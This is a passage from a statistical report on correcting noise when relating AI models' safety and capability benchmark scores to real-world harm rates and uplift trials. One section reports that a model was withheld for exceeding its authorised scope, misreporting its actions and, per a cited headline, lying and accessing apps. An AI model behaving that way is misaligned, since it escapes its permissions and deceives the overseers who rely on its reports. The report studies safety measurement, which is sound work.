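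For example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of self-harm prompts and 4.9 per cent of hateful or toxic ones. In WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, self-harm requests made up 0.05 per cent of the total and hateful or toxic requests 0.14 per cent. Multiplying each failure rate by the matching share gives about 1 expected failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 for hateful or toxic content. The expected frequency is therefore about six times as high for hateful or toxic content, although the failure rate is only about twice as high.

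For a single type of request, this weighting only changes the units of the slope, as long as that type's share of all requests stays the same from release to release. The weighting matters when the analyst adds several types together or when users start asking for different things. It does not account for how bad each failure is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish between levels of severity.

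### Predicting uplift from several benchmarks

Because uplift depends on several abilities at once, the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose uses several benchmarks:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the slope for that benchmark when the other scores stay the same. The benchmarks would differ by type of harm. The suggested benchmarks for biological risks are a test of following instructions combined with graduate-level biology exams. For cyberattacks, they are tests of general coding and of writing exploits. A developer would run human trials only as spot checks and when the predicted uplift crosses a set threshold.

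The idea is practical, but there is little data to fit it. In January 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public studies of language models on harmful tasks, only five of which gave an uplift ratio.

| Task | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|
| Draft plans to acquire bioweapons | 2.1 |
| Draft plans to acquire bioweapons (later trial) | Opus 4: 2.5; Sonnet 4: 1.7; Sonnet 3.7: 1.5 |
| Reconstruct a virus | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |
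| Research tasks for creating a biological threat | 1.15 |
| Plan a bioweapons attack | 0.94 |

No task has uplift ratios for more than three models. Ratios for different tasks shouldn't be fitted with one line, because a model that doubles performance at planning may help much less with laboratory work. With three models, a formula with two benchmarks and a constant fits the data perfectly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to uplift. Using one benchmark leaves only one degree of freedom for checking the fit, and intervals from so few points are very wide.

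Vaccaro and colleagues also couldn't find sample sizes for the trials on the two tasks with three models. Without sample sizes or some measure of spread, an analyst can't estimate the noise in the ratios and so can't subtract it from the naive covariance.

### Missing scores

Comparisons across releases also lose data because developers keep changing the benchmarks they report. Baack and colleagues found 231 benchmarks in the announcements of the 139 releases. Of these, 38.5 per cent appeared for only one release, and 63.2 per cent were reported by only one developer. AIME 2025, a mathematics test, was the most popular and appeared in 46.8 per cent of the announcements. The fifteenth most popular appeared in 16 per cent.

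They looked at announcements and left out model cards, which are more technical and often contain safety results. But developers rarely publish scores on the same safety benchmarks, either. Stanford HAI looked for published results for seven leading models on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI, and found none for most combinations of model and benchmark. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two benchmarks.

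Developers have a reason to leave poor results out of their announcements, so missing scores may bias the estimate as well as reduce the number of data points. Independent evaluators can fill some of the gaps by running one benchmark on every model they can still use. This is easier for the 104 of the 139 releases whose weights anyone could download. But people can run those models on their own computers, so no single organisation has a full log of how they behave in use.

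### Releases that never happen

Other models have scores but no data on real-world harm because their developers did not release them. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorised scope and reporting its actions, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Yet people had expected it to be much more capable, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

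Such decisions can bias the slope, depending on what the developer based them on. Suppose a developer has eight candidate models, and the harm each would cause if released depends on its benchmark score and on its tendency to exceed permissions, which a second test detects. The table shows this harm for each model.

| Benchmark score | Harm if the model passes the second test | Harm if it fails |
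|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 |

With all eight models, the slope is 1. If the developer holds back both models that score 40, the slope for the other six is still 1. Choosing which models to release based only on their benchmark scores narrows the range of scores, which makes the estimate less precise, but it doesn't bias the slope.

Suppose the developer holds back the two models that score 30 or more and fail the second test. The slope for the remaining six falls to 0.61 because the only high scorers left are those that stay within their permissions, so the benchmark looks less closely related to harm than it is. If the developer instead releases its most capable models even if they fail, and holds back the two that score 20 or less and fail, the slope rises to 1.39.

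If the analyst's score is a capability benchmark, GPT-6.1 Astra resembles the case with a slope of 0.61. It was apparently a capable model with poor conduct, so leaving it out makes capable models look safer. If the score comes from the evaluations used to decide whether to release it, leaving it out only narrows the range of scores.

Adding the second test to the regression brings the benchmark's slope back to 1 in both biased cases. This is a good reason to use several benchmarks, but the correction works only if the analyst has the results of every test that both influenced the decision and predicts harm.

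Selecting releases by their measured scores doesn't bias the measured slope, but it can bias the slope after correction for noise. Suppose true scores have a variance of 8, independent noise adds a variance of 2, and the true slope is 1. The noise shrinks the measured slope to 0.8, and dividing by the reliability of 0.8 (8/10) restores it. If the developer holds back models with high measured scores, the measured slope stays at about 0.8, but the variance of the measured scores might fall from 10 to 5. If an analyst still subtracts a noise variance of 2, the calculated reliability is 0.6 (3/5) and the corrected slope is 1.33.

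Uplift results can also be missing because of what the trials found. All four studies that Vaccaro and colleagues listed without a ratio found no significant effect. If researchers tend to omit the ratio when uplift is small, the published ratios will be too high on average, especially for weaker models, and the slope will be too flat. Reserving new trials for models with high predicted uplift is less of a problem, because the prediction depends only on benchmark scores that are already in the regression. But it would still leave few results for low-scoring models, which are needed to estimate the slope precisely.

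## Measuring the noise in scores and harm rates

Once an analyst has chosen the releases, the score and the measure of harm, the naive covariance is easy to compute. Correcting it also requires estimating how noisy each measurement is and how much the noise in the scores covaries with the noise in the harm rates.

### Items and repeated runs

Suppose a release passes a share p of a benchmark's n items. If the items are a random sample of suitable ones and each answer either passes or fails, the noise in the score has a variance of

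p(1 − p)/n

The standard error is the square root of this binomial variance. It is 2.2 percentage points for a release that passes half of 500 items, and 1.5 points for one that passes 93 per cent of 300 items.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this variance into data noise, which comes from the choice of items, and prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. An analyst can separate the two by running every item several times. The prediction noise is the variance within items, and the data noise is the variance between the items' averages, minus the prediction noise that remains in those averages.

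For example, suppose a release always passes 90 per cent of the items and has a 30 per cent chance of passing each of the others. Its pass rate is 93 per cent, and the variance per item is 0.93 × 0.07, or 0.065. Prediction noise accounts for 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021 of this, and data noise for the other 0.044. Running every item five times and averaging would cut the prediction noise to 0.004 but leave the data noise unchanged.

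Some evaluators instead run the whole benchmark a few times and report how much the total score varies. This misses the data noise, because the items are the same in every run. It also gives an imprecise estimate of the prediction noise. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, Wang found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times that of an estimate based on the individual items.

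Testing every release on the same items reduces the noise in comparisons between them. An easy set of items raises every release's score, and a shift that all releases share doesn't affect the covariance across them. If the noise in two models' scores were independent, the difference between the scores would have twice the noise variance of one score. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that the difference usually has about the same noise variance as one score, so using the same items removes about half of the noise variance in the difference. This evidence comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and the pattern may not hold as well for safety tests.

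### When the noise swamps the differences

How much this noise matters depends on the score's reliability:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The table applies this to two invented benchmarks, with the noise in each release's score treated as independent.

| | Capability benchmark | Safety benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 300 |
| Mean pass rate | 50% | 93% |
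| True spread (standard deviation) | 15 points | 1.5 points |
| True variance | 225 | 2.25 |
| Noise variance | 5.0 | 2.17 |
| Reliability | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The safety benchmark has less noise than the capability benchmark, but the releases' scores on it differ so little that noise makes up half of the measured variance. Noise unrelated to the harm rates would shrink the slope by 2 per cent for the capability benchmark and by about half for the safety benchmark. If all the releases answered the same items and Wang's rule held, the safety benchmark's reliability would be 0.67, which is still low.

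Averaging repeated measurements raises reliability. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, use the standard formula for K measurements with independent noise, where ρ is the reliability of one measurement:

reliability of the average = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Five separate sets of 300 items would raise the safety benchmark's reliability from 0.51 to 0.84. Running the same 300 items five times would raise it only to 0.58 if two-thirds of the noise comes from the choice of items, as in the earlier example. Reaching 0.9 would take about 2,600 items.

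Scores on real safety benchmarks can be bunched just as closely near the maximum. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited the results of 81 models on HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests from Stanford. They counted a response as a pass only if two language-model graders both gave it a perfect score. Even so, the average pass rate was between 0.92 and 0.94 on three of the four datasets that test whether models refuse harmful requests: AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest.

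The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 0.67 and separated the models much better. Closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507, a gap of 27 points, while the binomial standard error for a model with an average score is about 2.4 points. However, Stewart and colleagues also found that HarmBench measures more than one ability. They predicted models' responses better with separate abilities for refusing direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests to reproduce copyrighted text than with a single ability. The abilities for direct requests and copyright correlated at only 0.45.

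A reliable total score can therefore still be a poor indicator of a particular harm. An analyst studying dangerous advice might do better to use only HarmBench's 199 direct requests, even though using fewer items raises the standard error to about 3.3 points.

### Prompts

The wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options can also change a score. Li and Ni tested 15 open models on 2,365 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. They combined four wordings with four orders to make 16 versions of the test, and ran each version twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two.

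Qwen2-1.5B scored 3.8 points below Llama-3.2-3B with no examples but 16.6 points above it with two. Averaging the two settings put Qwen2-1.5B ahead by 6.4 points and hid the reversal. Formatting partly caused the reversal. When Li and Ni presented the two examples as earlier chat turns instead of placing them in the question, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.89.

Averaging would hide a reversal this large. Li and Ni recommend averaging over details that a reported result doesn't mention, such as the exact wording, and keeping results separate for settings it does mention, such as the number of examples. For a comparison across releases, this means choosing one setting and running every release on the same set of wordings. If the wordings differ between releases, adding more items will not remove the resulting error. The noise from prompts is the scatter between wordings that remains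 after subtracting each wording's average effect across all releases.

### Graders

Many safety tests rely on a language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and a different judge would give a different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out how each source of noise shrinks. In simplified form, with N items, V prompt wordings and M graders:

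noise variance = item variance/N + prompt variance/V + grader variance/M + interactions

An interaction occurs, for example, when two graders disagree about one particular item. Adding items reduces the first term but not the prompt or grader terms, so scores on a benchmark with thousands of items can have a tiny reported standard error and still depend heavily on the grader.

Messing estimated these terms for 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which 94 per cent of the ratings were "safe". The choice of grader accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the average rating, and disagreements between graders over particular items for another 16.7 per cent. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5 per cent. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent but require nine times as many ratings.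 By contrast, differences between items made up about 80 per cent of the variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key instead of a grader.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared the effects of graders and prompts more directly. The study tested 13 open models on all 25 combinations of prompts and grading methods from five safety benchmarks. All five methods graded the same responses, so any difference between them on the same prompts came from the grading alone.

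The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 points when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed only the grading method, and 9.9 points when they changed only the prompts. The grading method mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, and they call the comparison suggestive. In the most extreme case, the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own grading method rated 97 per cent of responses to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four methods rated between 12 and 45 per cent of them as unsafe.

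These figures overstate the problem for a comparison across releases, because a grader that is equally strict with every release leaves the covariance unchanged. The problem arises when a grader is stricter with some releases than with others, perhaps because it penalizes their style. Messing's analysis does not estimate this difference in strictness, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell's rankings do show it, because a shift that affects every model equally cannot change the models' order.

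When Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions grader, the safest model always ranked among the safest three, but one model tuned for finance ranged across nine positions. Most of the instability was in the middle of the ranking. Successive releases from one developer are often close together, so their order may be just as sensitive to the grader. Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy.

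### Conversations and participants

The binomial formula also works for harm rates. When incidents are rare, the standard error of their count is roughly the square root of the count. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and found disallowed harassment in 63.4 per 100,000 and disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 per 100,000. Those rates correspond to about 444 and 26 incidents, so the standard errors are about 5 per cent of the harassment rate and 20 per cent of the self-harm rate.

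The binomial formula assumes that responses are independent, which fails when a few users cause many of the incidents. If a sample contains ten responses from each user, and the results of any two responses from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the true noise variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times the binomial figure. Sampling one response per user avoids this problem.

Rates also drift while a release is in use. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 responses a week for four weeks and finds 50, 60, 75 and 55 incidents. The average is 60, and the binomial formula gives that average a noise variance of 15. Estimating the variance from the scatter between weeks gives 29, which is higher because it also includes changes in what users asked for. But if the developer changed the system prompt in the third week, the jump may be a real change in the release's behaviour, and it would be better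 to treat the periods before and after separately.

In an uplift trial, the variance of the difference in success rates is the sum of the two groups' binomial variances. If half of the people with the model succeed and a quarter of those without it do, the uplift is 25 points. The standard error is 23 points with eight people in each group and 4.7 points with 200 in each.

### When the two measurements share noise

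If the score and the harm rate come from separate samples and graders, their noise is usually uncorrelated, and the only bias it causes in the slope is attenuation toward zero. The noise can be correlated if the two measurements share conversations, a grader or a training run.

**Shared conversations** produce correlated noise, as in online experiments. Suppose a developer computes a release's score and harm rate from the same 10,000 conversations. An automated test flags 2 per cent of them as unsafe, reviewers find harm in 1 per cent, and 0.6 per cent are in both groups. The covariance between the two labels across conversations is 0.006 − 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0058, and dividing it by 10,000 gives the noise covariance. The factor of 4 used for experiments doesn't apply here, because each figure is a single average and not a difference between two halves. The noise in the two figures has a correlation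 of 0.42.

If only some conversations are in both samples, the formula becomes

noise covariance = (shared conversations × covariance among conversations) / (conversations behind the score × conversations behind the harm rate)

If the score and the harm rate are measured on separate conversations, the noise in one is uncorrelated with the noise in the other. A developer with a single batch can therefore split it at random and take the score from one half and the harm rate from the other, though this doubles the noise variance in each.

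**Shared graders** are harder to deal with because their errors don't shrink as the samples grow. Williams and colleagues used the same GPT-5 graders on simulated conversations before release and on real ones afterwards. This makes the rates comparable, but a grader that misclassifies responses because of one release's style will probably do so in both sets. Small errors matter when harm is rare. Wrongly flagging one response in 50,000 adds 2 incidents per 100,000, which is more than half the self-harm rate they found for GPT-5.4. They also had to recompute GPT-5's scores on the "Challenging Prompts" tests because the graders had changed.

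An analyst can estimate the shared error by having two graders judge the same responses. Here are invented results for two releases, P and Q. The score is the percentage of unsafe answers, and harm is the number of incidents per 100,000 responses.

| | Score of P | Score of Q | Harm of P | Harm of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 50 | 64 |
| Grader 2 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 62 | 72 |

Grader 2 is stricter throughout, which isn't a problem in itself. But Grader 1 puts Q above P by 3 points on score and 14 on harm, and Grader 2 by 1 and 10, so they disagree about the gap by 2 points on score and 4 on harm. Each disagreement combines four errors, one from each grader on each release, so we divide by 4 to estimate the variance and covariance of a single error. The variance is 2²/4 = 1 for score and 4²/4 = 4 for harm, and the covariance is 2 × 4/4 = 2. An estimate from two graders and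 two releases is very rough, and a real analysis should average over more of both.

Using one grader for the score and another for the harm rate removes the covariance if their errors are unrelated. But two language models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so having people check a sample is worthwhile.

**A shared training run** can also make errors correlated. Li and Ni measured this in image classifiers by computing two scores for how difficult each training image was. When both scores came from the same run, their errors correlated at +0.28. In a simulation, an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between two such scores by 0.15. Li and Ni addressed this by taking the two scores from different runs.

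This remedy doesn't suit releases, because users get the model from one training run. If luck in that run makes a release both score worse and cause more harm, the effect is a real property of the release and belongs in the true covariance. It would count as noise only if the analyst were comparing training methods instead of releases.

### The resulting estimates

For each release, the corrections require the variance of the noise in its score, the variance of the noise in its harm rate, and the covariance between the two noises. The next table shows these calculations for P, Q and a third invented release, R, using Grader 1's results.

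| Release | Score | Harm | Responses sampled for harm | Score noise variance | Harm noise variance | Noise covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6.5 | 50 | 500,000 | 2.0 | 14.0 | 2 |
| Q | 9.5 | 64 | 250,000 | 2.4 | 29.6 | 2 |
| R | 4.0 | 40 | 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2 |

All three releases answered the same 300 items, so the noise variance of the score is half the binomial variance, following Wang's rule, plus 1 for the grader. The noise variance of the harm rate is the full binomial variance plus 4 for the grader. The noise covariance comes entirely from the shared grader, because the test items and the real conversations are separate. On average, the noise variances are 2.0 for the score and 17.2 for the harm rate, and the noise covariance is 2.

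An analyst who compares changes instead of levels can find the noise in each change by adding the noise variances and covariances of the two adjacent releases. The change from P to Q has noise variances of 4.4 for score and 43.6 for harm, and a noise covariance of 4. Q's errors are added in this change and subtracted in the next one, so relating a change in score to the following change in harm would reverse the sign of the shared noise. Li and Ni simulated a similar case, in which steps that tended to continue in the same direction appeared to reverse, and dividing by the reliability could not correct the estimate.

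## Three ways to correct the estimate

An analyst can use noise estimates like those for releases P, Q and R to correct the slope between scores and harm. Bibaut and colleagues adapted three corrections from instrumental-variable statistics to archives of experiments: total covariance, jackknife instrumental variables estimation (JIVE) and limited information maximum likelihood (LIML). An analyst can run all three on model releases after making small changes.

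An invented example with a known answer lets us compare them. Suppose a developer has made so many releases that it no longer matters which ones happen to be in the comparison. True scores have a variance of 1, and each extra point of score adds 0.2 to harm. Other causes, unrelated to the score, also make harm differ between releases, with a variance of 1. Measurement then adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5 to the scores and 0.5 to the harm rates. The developer sees

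variance of scores = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

variance of harm = 0.2² + 1 + 0.5 = 1.54

covariance = 0.2

The naive slope is 0.2/1.5 = 0.13, a third below the true slope of 0.2.

### Total covariance

The simplest correction is to subtract the noise and then compute the slope:

slope = (naive covariance − noise covariance) / (measured variance of scores − noise variance of scores)

In the example, this gives (0.2 − 0)/(1.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. The correction also works when the noise is correlated. In the earlier clickbait example, the naive covariance was 1.7 and the measured variance of clicks was 5, while the noise had a covariance of 2 and a variance of 4. The corrected slope is (1.7 − 2)/(5 − 4) = −0.3, which is the true slope. The formula doesn't use the noise variance of the harm rates, so the analyst needs it only to correct the correlation.

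Bibaut and colleagues assume that the noise per user is the same in every experiment, so they subtract a single figure, which they can estimate very precisely because Netflix has data from its whole user base. A developer tests some releases far more thoroughly than others, so it is better to calculate each release's noise separately and subtract the average. The noise of a typical release is a poor substitute for that average. Suppose two releases each pass half their items, but one answers 100 items and the other 900. Their noise variances are 25 and 2.8 (in squared percentage points), which average 13.9. A release with 500 items, the average number, would have a noise variance of only 5. If the analyst gives some releases more weight in the covariance, the average noise needs to use the same weights.

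Releases P, Q and R had scores of 6.5, 9.5 and 4.0 and harm rates of 50, 64 and 40. Dividing the sums of squares and products by K − 1 = 2 instead of K gives a variance of 7.6 for the scores and a covariance of 33.2, so the naive slope is 4.4. Dividing by K would leave only two-thirds of the noise in these figures, so subtracting all of it would overcorrect. The average noise variance of the scores and the noise covariance were both 2. Subtracting them leaves a variance of 5.6 and a covariance of 31.2, which raises the slope to 5.6.

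Removing a positive noise covariance makes the slope steeper here because the noise's own slope, 2/2 = 1, was pulling the estimate down.

The correction can also give impossible results. Subtracting the noise variance lowers the variance of the harm rates of P, Q and R from 145.3 to 128.1, and the corrected correlation between score and harm is 1.17, although no true correlation can exceed 1. The three measured points happen to lie closer to a straight line than measurements this noisy usually would, so subtracting the expected noise pushes the correlation above 1. In other data, the subtraction could leave the variance of the scores close to zero, which would make the slope enormous, or below zero, which would reverse its sign.

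A mistake in the noise estimate distorts the corrected slope most when reliability is low. The safety benchmark in the previous section had a true variance of 2.25 and a noise variance of 2.17. Overestimating the noise by 20 per cent would make the corrected slope 24 per cent too steep, and underestimating it by the same amount would make the slope 16 per cent too shallow. For the capability benchmark, with a true variance of 225 and a noise variance of 5, the same mistakes would change the slope by less than half a per cent.

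### JIVE

JIVE removes noise without a separate estimate of how much there is. A release's failure rate is an average over items, so squaring it multiplies each item's result by itself and by every other item's result. Random errors on different items are unrelated, so the products of different items are right on average. JIVE leaves out the products of each item with itself, because they include the item's squared error, which is never negative and so inflates the variance.

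Suppose a release fails k of n items. Squaring the failure rate gives k²/n². Of the k² products of two failures, k are failures multiplied by themselves. Leaving these out gives

corrected square = k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1))

For a release that fails 10 of 115 items, the squared failure rate falls from 0.00756 to 0.00687. The difference, 0.00070, is the binomial noise variance of the failure rate (with n − 1 in place of n). For a simple pass rate, JIVE is therefore almost the same as subtracting each release's own noise. It is more useful when graders mark responses on a scale, because the binomial formula no longer applies. To get the corrected square, the analyst adds up the item scores, squares the total, subtracts the sum of the squared item scores and divides by n(n − 1).

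The product of the score and the harm rate needs the same treatment only if both come from the same conversations. In an earlier example, an automated test flagged 200 of 10,000 conversations, reviewers found harm in 100, and 60 were in both groups. The naive product of the two rates is 0.0002. JIVE removes the 60 cases in which a conversation's flag is multiplied by its own harm label:

(200 × 100 − 60) / (10,000 × 9,999) = 0.00019942

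The difference is 0.00000058, which equals the noise covariance from the previous section.

To get the slope, the analyst computes the corrected variance by averaging the corrected squares over all releases and subtracting the square of the overall average score. The analyst computes the covariance the same way from the products. Bibaut and colleagues show that the remaining bias shrinks as the total number of observations across all experiments grows, so adding experiments now helps. JIVE also doesn't require the noise to be the same in every experiment. At Netflix, it takes a lot of computing because it has to go through every user's data, but a benchmark has few enough items that this doesn't matter.

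JIVE can be written as a regression that changes the first stage of two-stage least squares. Yap (2024), in *Inference with Many Weak Instruments and Heterogeneity*, describes it as predicting each person's treatment from everyone else in the group. In the earlier four-person experiment, the flipped clicks were 5, 7, −4 and −6, and the prediction for everyone was the average, 0.5. JIVE predicts the first person's value from the other three, which gives −1, so the first person's luck can no longer be in both the prediction and the outcome.

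When all the releases answer the same items, the formula for the corrected square also removes the noise they share. That noise never added to the variance between releases, so the corrected variance comes out too small. For the safety benchmark, if half of the noise is shared, the corrected variance would be about 1.2 instead of 2.25, and the slope would be nearly twice as steep as it should be. Subtracting the full binomial variance from the total covariance has the same effect. JIVE can avoid this error by also leaving out the products of an item with itself when squaring the overall average, including products of two releases' results on the same item.

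### Splitting the items into halves

A simple version of JIVE avoids this complication. The analyst splits the benchmark's items at random into halves A and B, scores every release on each half, and computes

slope = covariance of half A with harm / covariance of half A with half B

The two halves have no items in common, so their noise is unrelated and their covariance equals the variance of the true scores. In the main example, halving the number of items doubles the noise variance in each half to 1, but the covariance between the halves is still 1, so the slope is 0.2/1 = 0.2. Half A is an instrumental variable for half B.

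A single split is less precise than JIVE because its estimate depends on which items fall in each half. The release with 10 failures in 115 items splits into halves of 57 and 58 items. If each half has 5 failures, the product of the two failure rates is 0.00756. If the smaller half has 2 and the larger has 8, the product is 0.00484. The average over every possible split is 0.00687, the same value JIVE gives.

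Neither method removes an error that affects all of a release's items. If a grader marks one release down for its style, the results on any two of its items will both contain that error, and so will their product. For P, Q and R, JIVE would remove the noise from the choice of items but not from the grader. An analyst with two graders can correct for this by multiplying results that differ in both item and grader, as long as the graders don't make the same mistakes.

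Canen and Enamorado (2026), in *When Predictions Become Regressors*, tested a similar method on simulated documents that a model had scored with error. As the second measurement for each document, they used the score of the most similar document in the other half of the data. The true slope was −2. With 20,000 documents and a lot of independent noise, the corrected slope had a root mean squared error of 0.33. When they gave the scoring model one error that affected every document, the root mean squared error rose to about 1.43, hardly better than the 1.50 for the uncorrected slope.

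They also found a case where the correction made the estimate worse. With little noise and only 5,000 documents, the typical error was 0.18 without the correction and 0.25 with it, because the random error it added outweighed the bias it removed. With 50,000 documents, the typical error was still 0.17 without the correction but fell to 0.09 with it.

### LIML and Deming regression

LIML fits a line that allows for noise in both the benchmark scores and the harm rates. Ordinary regression minimizes the vertical distances between the points and the line, which makes sense if only the harm rates are noisy. Total least squares allows for noise in both variables by minimizing the perpendicular distances, but those distances depend on the units, and the method assumes that noise is equally likely in every direction. Bibaut and colleagues show that LIML is equivalent to rescaling the plot so that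 the noise has the same variance in all directions, fitting total least squares, and converting the line back to the original units.

With one score, one harm outcome and independent noise, the rescaling just divides each variable by the standard deviation of its noise. The result is Deming regression. Let V be the measured variance of the scores, W the measured variance of the harm rates, C their covariance, and r the noise variance of harm divided by that of the scores. Then

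slope = [W − rV + √((W − rV)² + 4rC²)] / (2C)

If the noise is correlated, the rescaling must also remove the correlation.

LIML needs only the relative sizes of the noise variances and covariance. If an analyst overestimates all of them by the same proportion, the answer doesn't change, whereas the total covariance estimate does. However, LIML assumes that without noise, all the points would lie exactly on the line. In the main example they would not, because other causes also affect harm. Both noise variances are 0.5, so r is 1 and the slope is

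[0.04 + √(0.04² + 4 × 0.2²)] / 0.4 = 1.1

This is more than five times the true slope because LIML subtracts too much noise. Total covariance subtracts the amount of noise the analyst has estimated, whereas LIML keeps subtracting noise, in the proportions it is given, until the remaining variation fits a perfect line. Here it subtracts 1.32 from each variance, though only 0.5 of each is noise. That leaves the scores with a variance of 0.18, and dividing the covariance of 0.2 by 0.18 gives 1.1.

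The next table varies the scatter in harm from other causes and keeps everything else the same.

| Variance of harm from other causes | Naive | Total covariance | JIVE | LIML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.4 |

LIML is right in the top row, where the score accounts for all the true differences in harm. In lower rows, it treats more and more real variation as noise. The other estimators are unaffected because that variation is unrelated to the scores.

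LIML's proportional error is largest when the true relationship is weak. With a variance of 1 from other causes, a true slope of 5 gives a LIML slope of 5.2, only 4 per cent too steep. A true slope of 1 gives 1.6, and a true slope of 0.05 gives 1.03, about twenty times the true value. An analyst who used LIML to check whether a benchmark predicts harm could therefore mistake an almost useless benchmark for a strong predictor.

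Statisticians have long known about this problem in simpler settings. *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models* warns that analysts who fit lines by perpendicular distance often forget "equation error", the scatter that would remain even with perfect measurements. Leaving it out typically makes the estimated slope too steep.

### Simulations with and without direct effects

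The other causes in the example correspond to what Bibaut and colleagues call direct effects. For releases, these are effects on harm through routes that the benchmark doesn't measure. Bibaut and colleagues simulated experiments with two proxies, only the first of which had noise that was strongly correlated with the noise in the outcome.

Without direct effects, LIML and total covariance both came much closer to the true slopes than the naive estimator did, especially for the first proxy. LIML was more precise than total covariance because it uses the extra information that the true effects lie on a line. Its standard error was considerably smaller when the experiments were small.

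Bibaut and colleagues then added direct effects that met the INSIDE condition, meaning they were unrelated to the size of the effects on the proxies. As the experiments grew, the total covariance estimator still converged on the true slopes, but LIML no longer did, and its bias could be extreme. The simulations did not include JIVE, but it estimates the same covariance as the total covariance estimator, so direct effects of this kind should not bias it either.

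Direct effects do change what the slope means. When they are present, multiplying a change in the proxy by the slope predicts only the part of the change in the outcome that comes through the proxy, rather than the whole change. In the main example, scoring one point higher adds 0.2 to a release's expected harm, but other causes typically move harm by 1 in either direction, so even a perfect estimate of the slope would predict the harm of any single release badly.

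Direct effects of this kind bias LIML but not total covariance, so Bibaut and colleagues suggest that comparing the two estimates could be the basis for a test for such effects. A gap as large as the one between 0.2 and 1.1 would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't prove that there were direct effects, because LIML is biased in the same way if the analyst has underestimated the noise in the harm rates.

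### The dispute over JIVE

Economists have argued about whether JIVE is stable enough to use. Davidson and MacKinnon (2006), in *The case against JIVE*, found "no evidence to suggest that JIVE should ever be used". They compared it with two-stage least squares and LIML in simulations with 25 to 800 observations, repeating each one 500,000 times. JIVE's estimates were always more spread out than those of two-stage least squares, and often much more. JIVE was almost always worse than LIML in every respect and did particularly badly when the instruments were weak, which is when researchers most need a correction.

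The cause is that JIVE removes noise from the variance of the treatment and then divides by what is left. When there is little true variance, what is left will sometimes be close to zero by chance, and the slope will be huge. Such estimates are common enough that JIVE has no finite mean or variance. In a longer 2004 version of the paper, Davidson and MacKinnon describe a simulation in which changing the compiler (the software that turns code into a runnable program) produced very different figures for the average error, even though the random numbers were the same. They therefore judged the estimators by their medians and by the range that contained the middle 90 per cent of estimates.

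LIML has no finite mean either, and total covariance also divides by a corrected variance, so this is a general problem with removing noise when the true scores vary little. An analyst should check that the corrected variance of the scores is well above zero before trusting any of these slopes.

Two pairs of economists who had worked on JIVE replied. Ackerberg and Devereux (2006), *Comment on 'The case against JIVE'*, proposed two improved versions. The better one, UIJIVE, removes slightly less than the whole of each observation from its own prediction. Davidson and MacKinnon reran their simulations and found that UIJIVE's estimates were often much less spread out than LIML's when the instruments were weak. They concluded that it "may well be worth using in practice". They also accepted Sören Blomquist and Matz Dahlberg's point that the simulations covered a very simple case. Ackerberg and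 Devereux (2009), *Improved JIVE Estimators for Overidentified Linear Models with and without Heteroskedasticity*, later reported that both new versions had significantly less bias than the original JIVE in small samples.

The case against JIVE is weaker for releases because these simulations rest on two assumptions that favour LIML. The instruments affected the outcome only through the treatment, so there were no direct effects to bias LIML, and every observation had the same amount of noise. The noise is unlikely to be equal across a set of releases.

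JIVE's standard errors can still be misleading. Yap simulated court cases in which 400 judges, each with five cases, served as instruments. A test at the 5 per cent level should reject the true slope 5 per cent of the time. A standard test that uses JIVE rejected it up to 36 per cent of the time, and did worst when the judges did not differ in how they decided cases. Two-stage least squares rejected it every time in that situation. Yap's test, which estimates the variance by leaving out three observations at a time, rejected the true slope between 4.4 and 6.0 per cent of the time across all scenarios.

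### LIML when the noise is unequal

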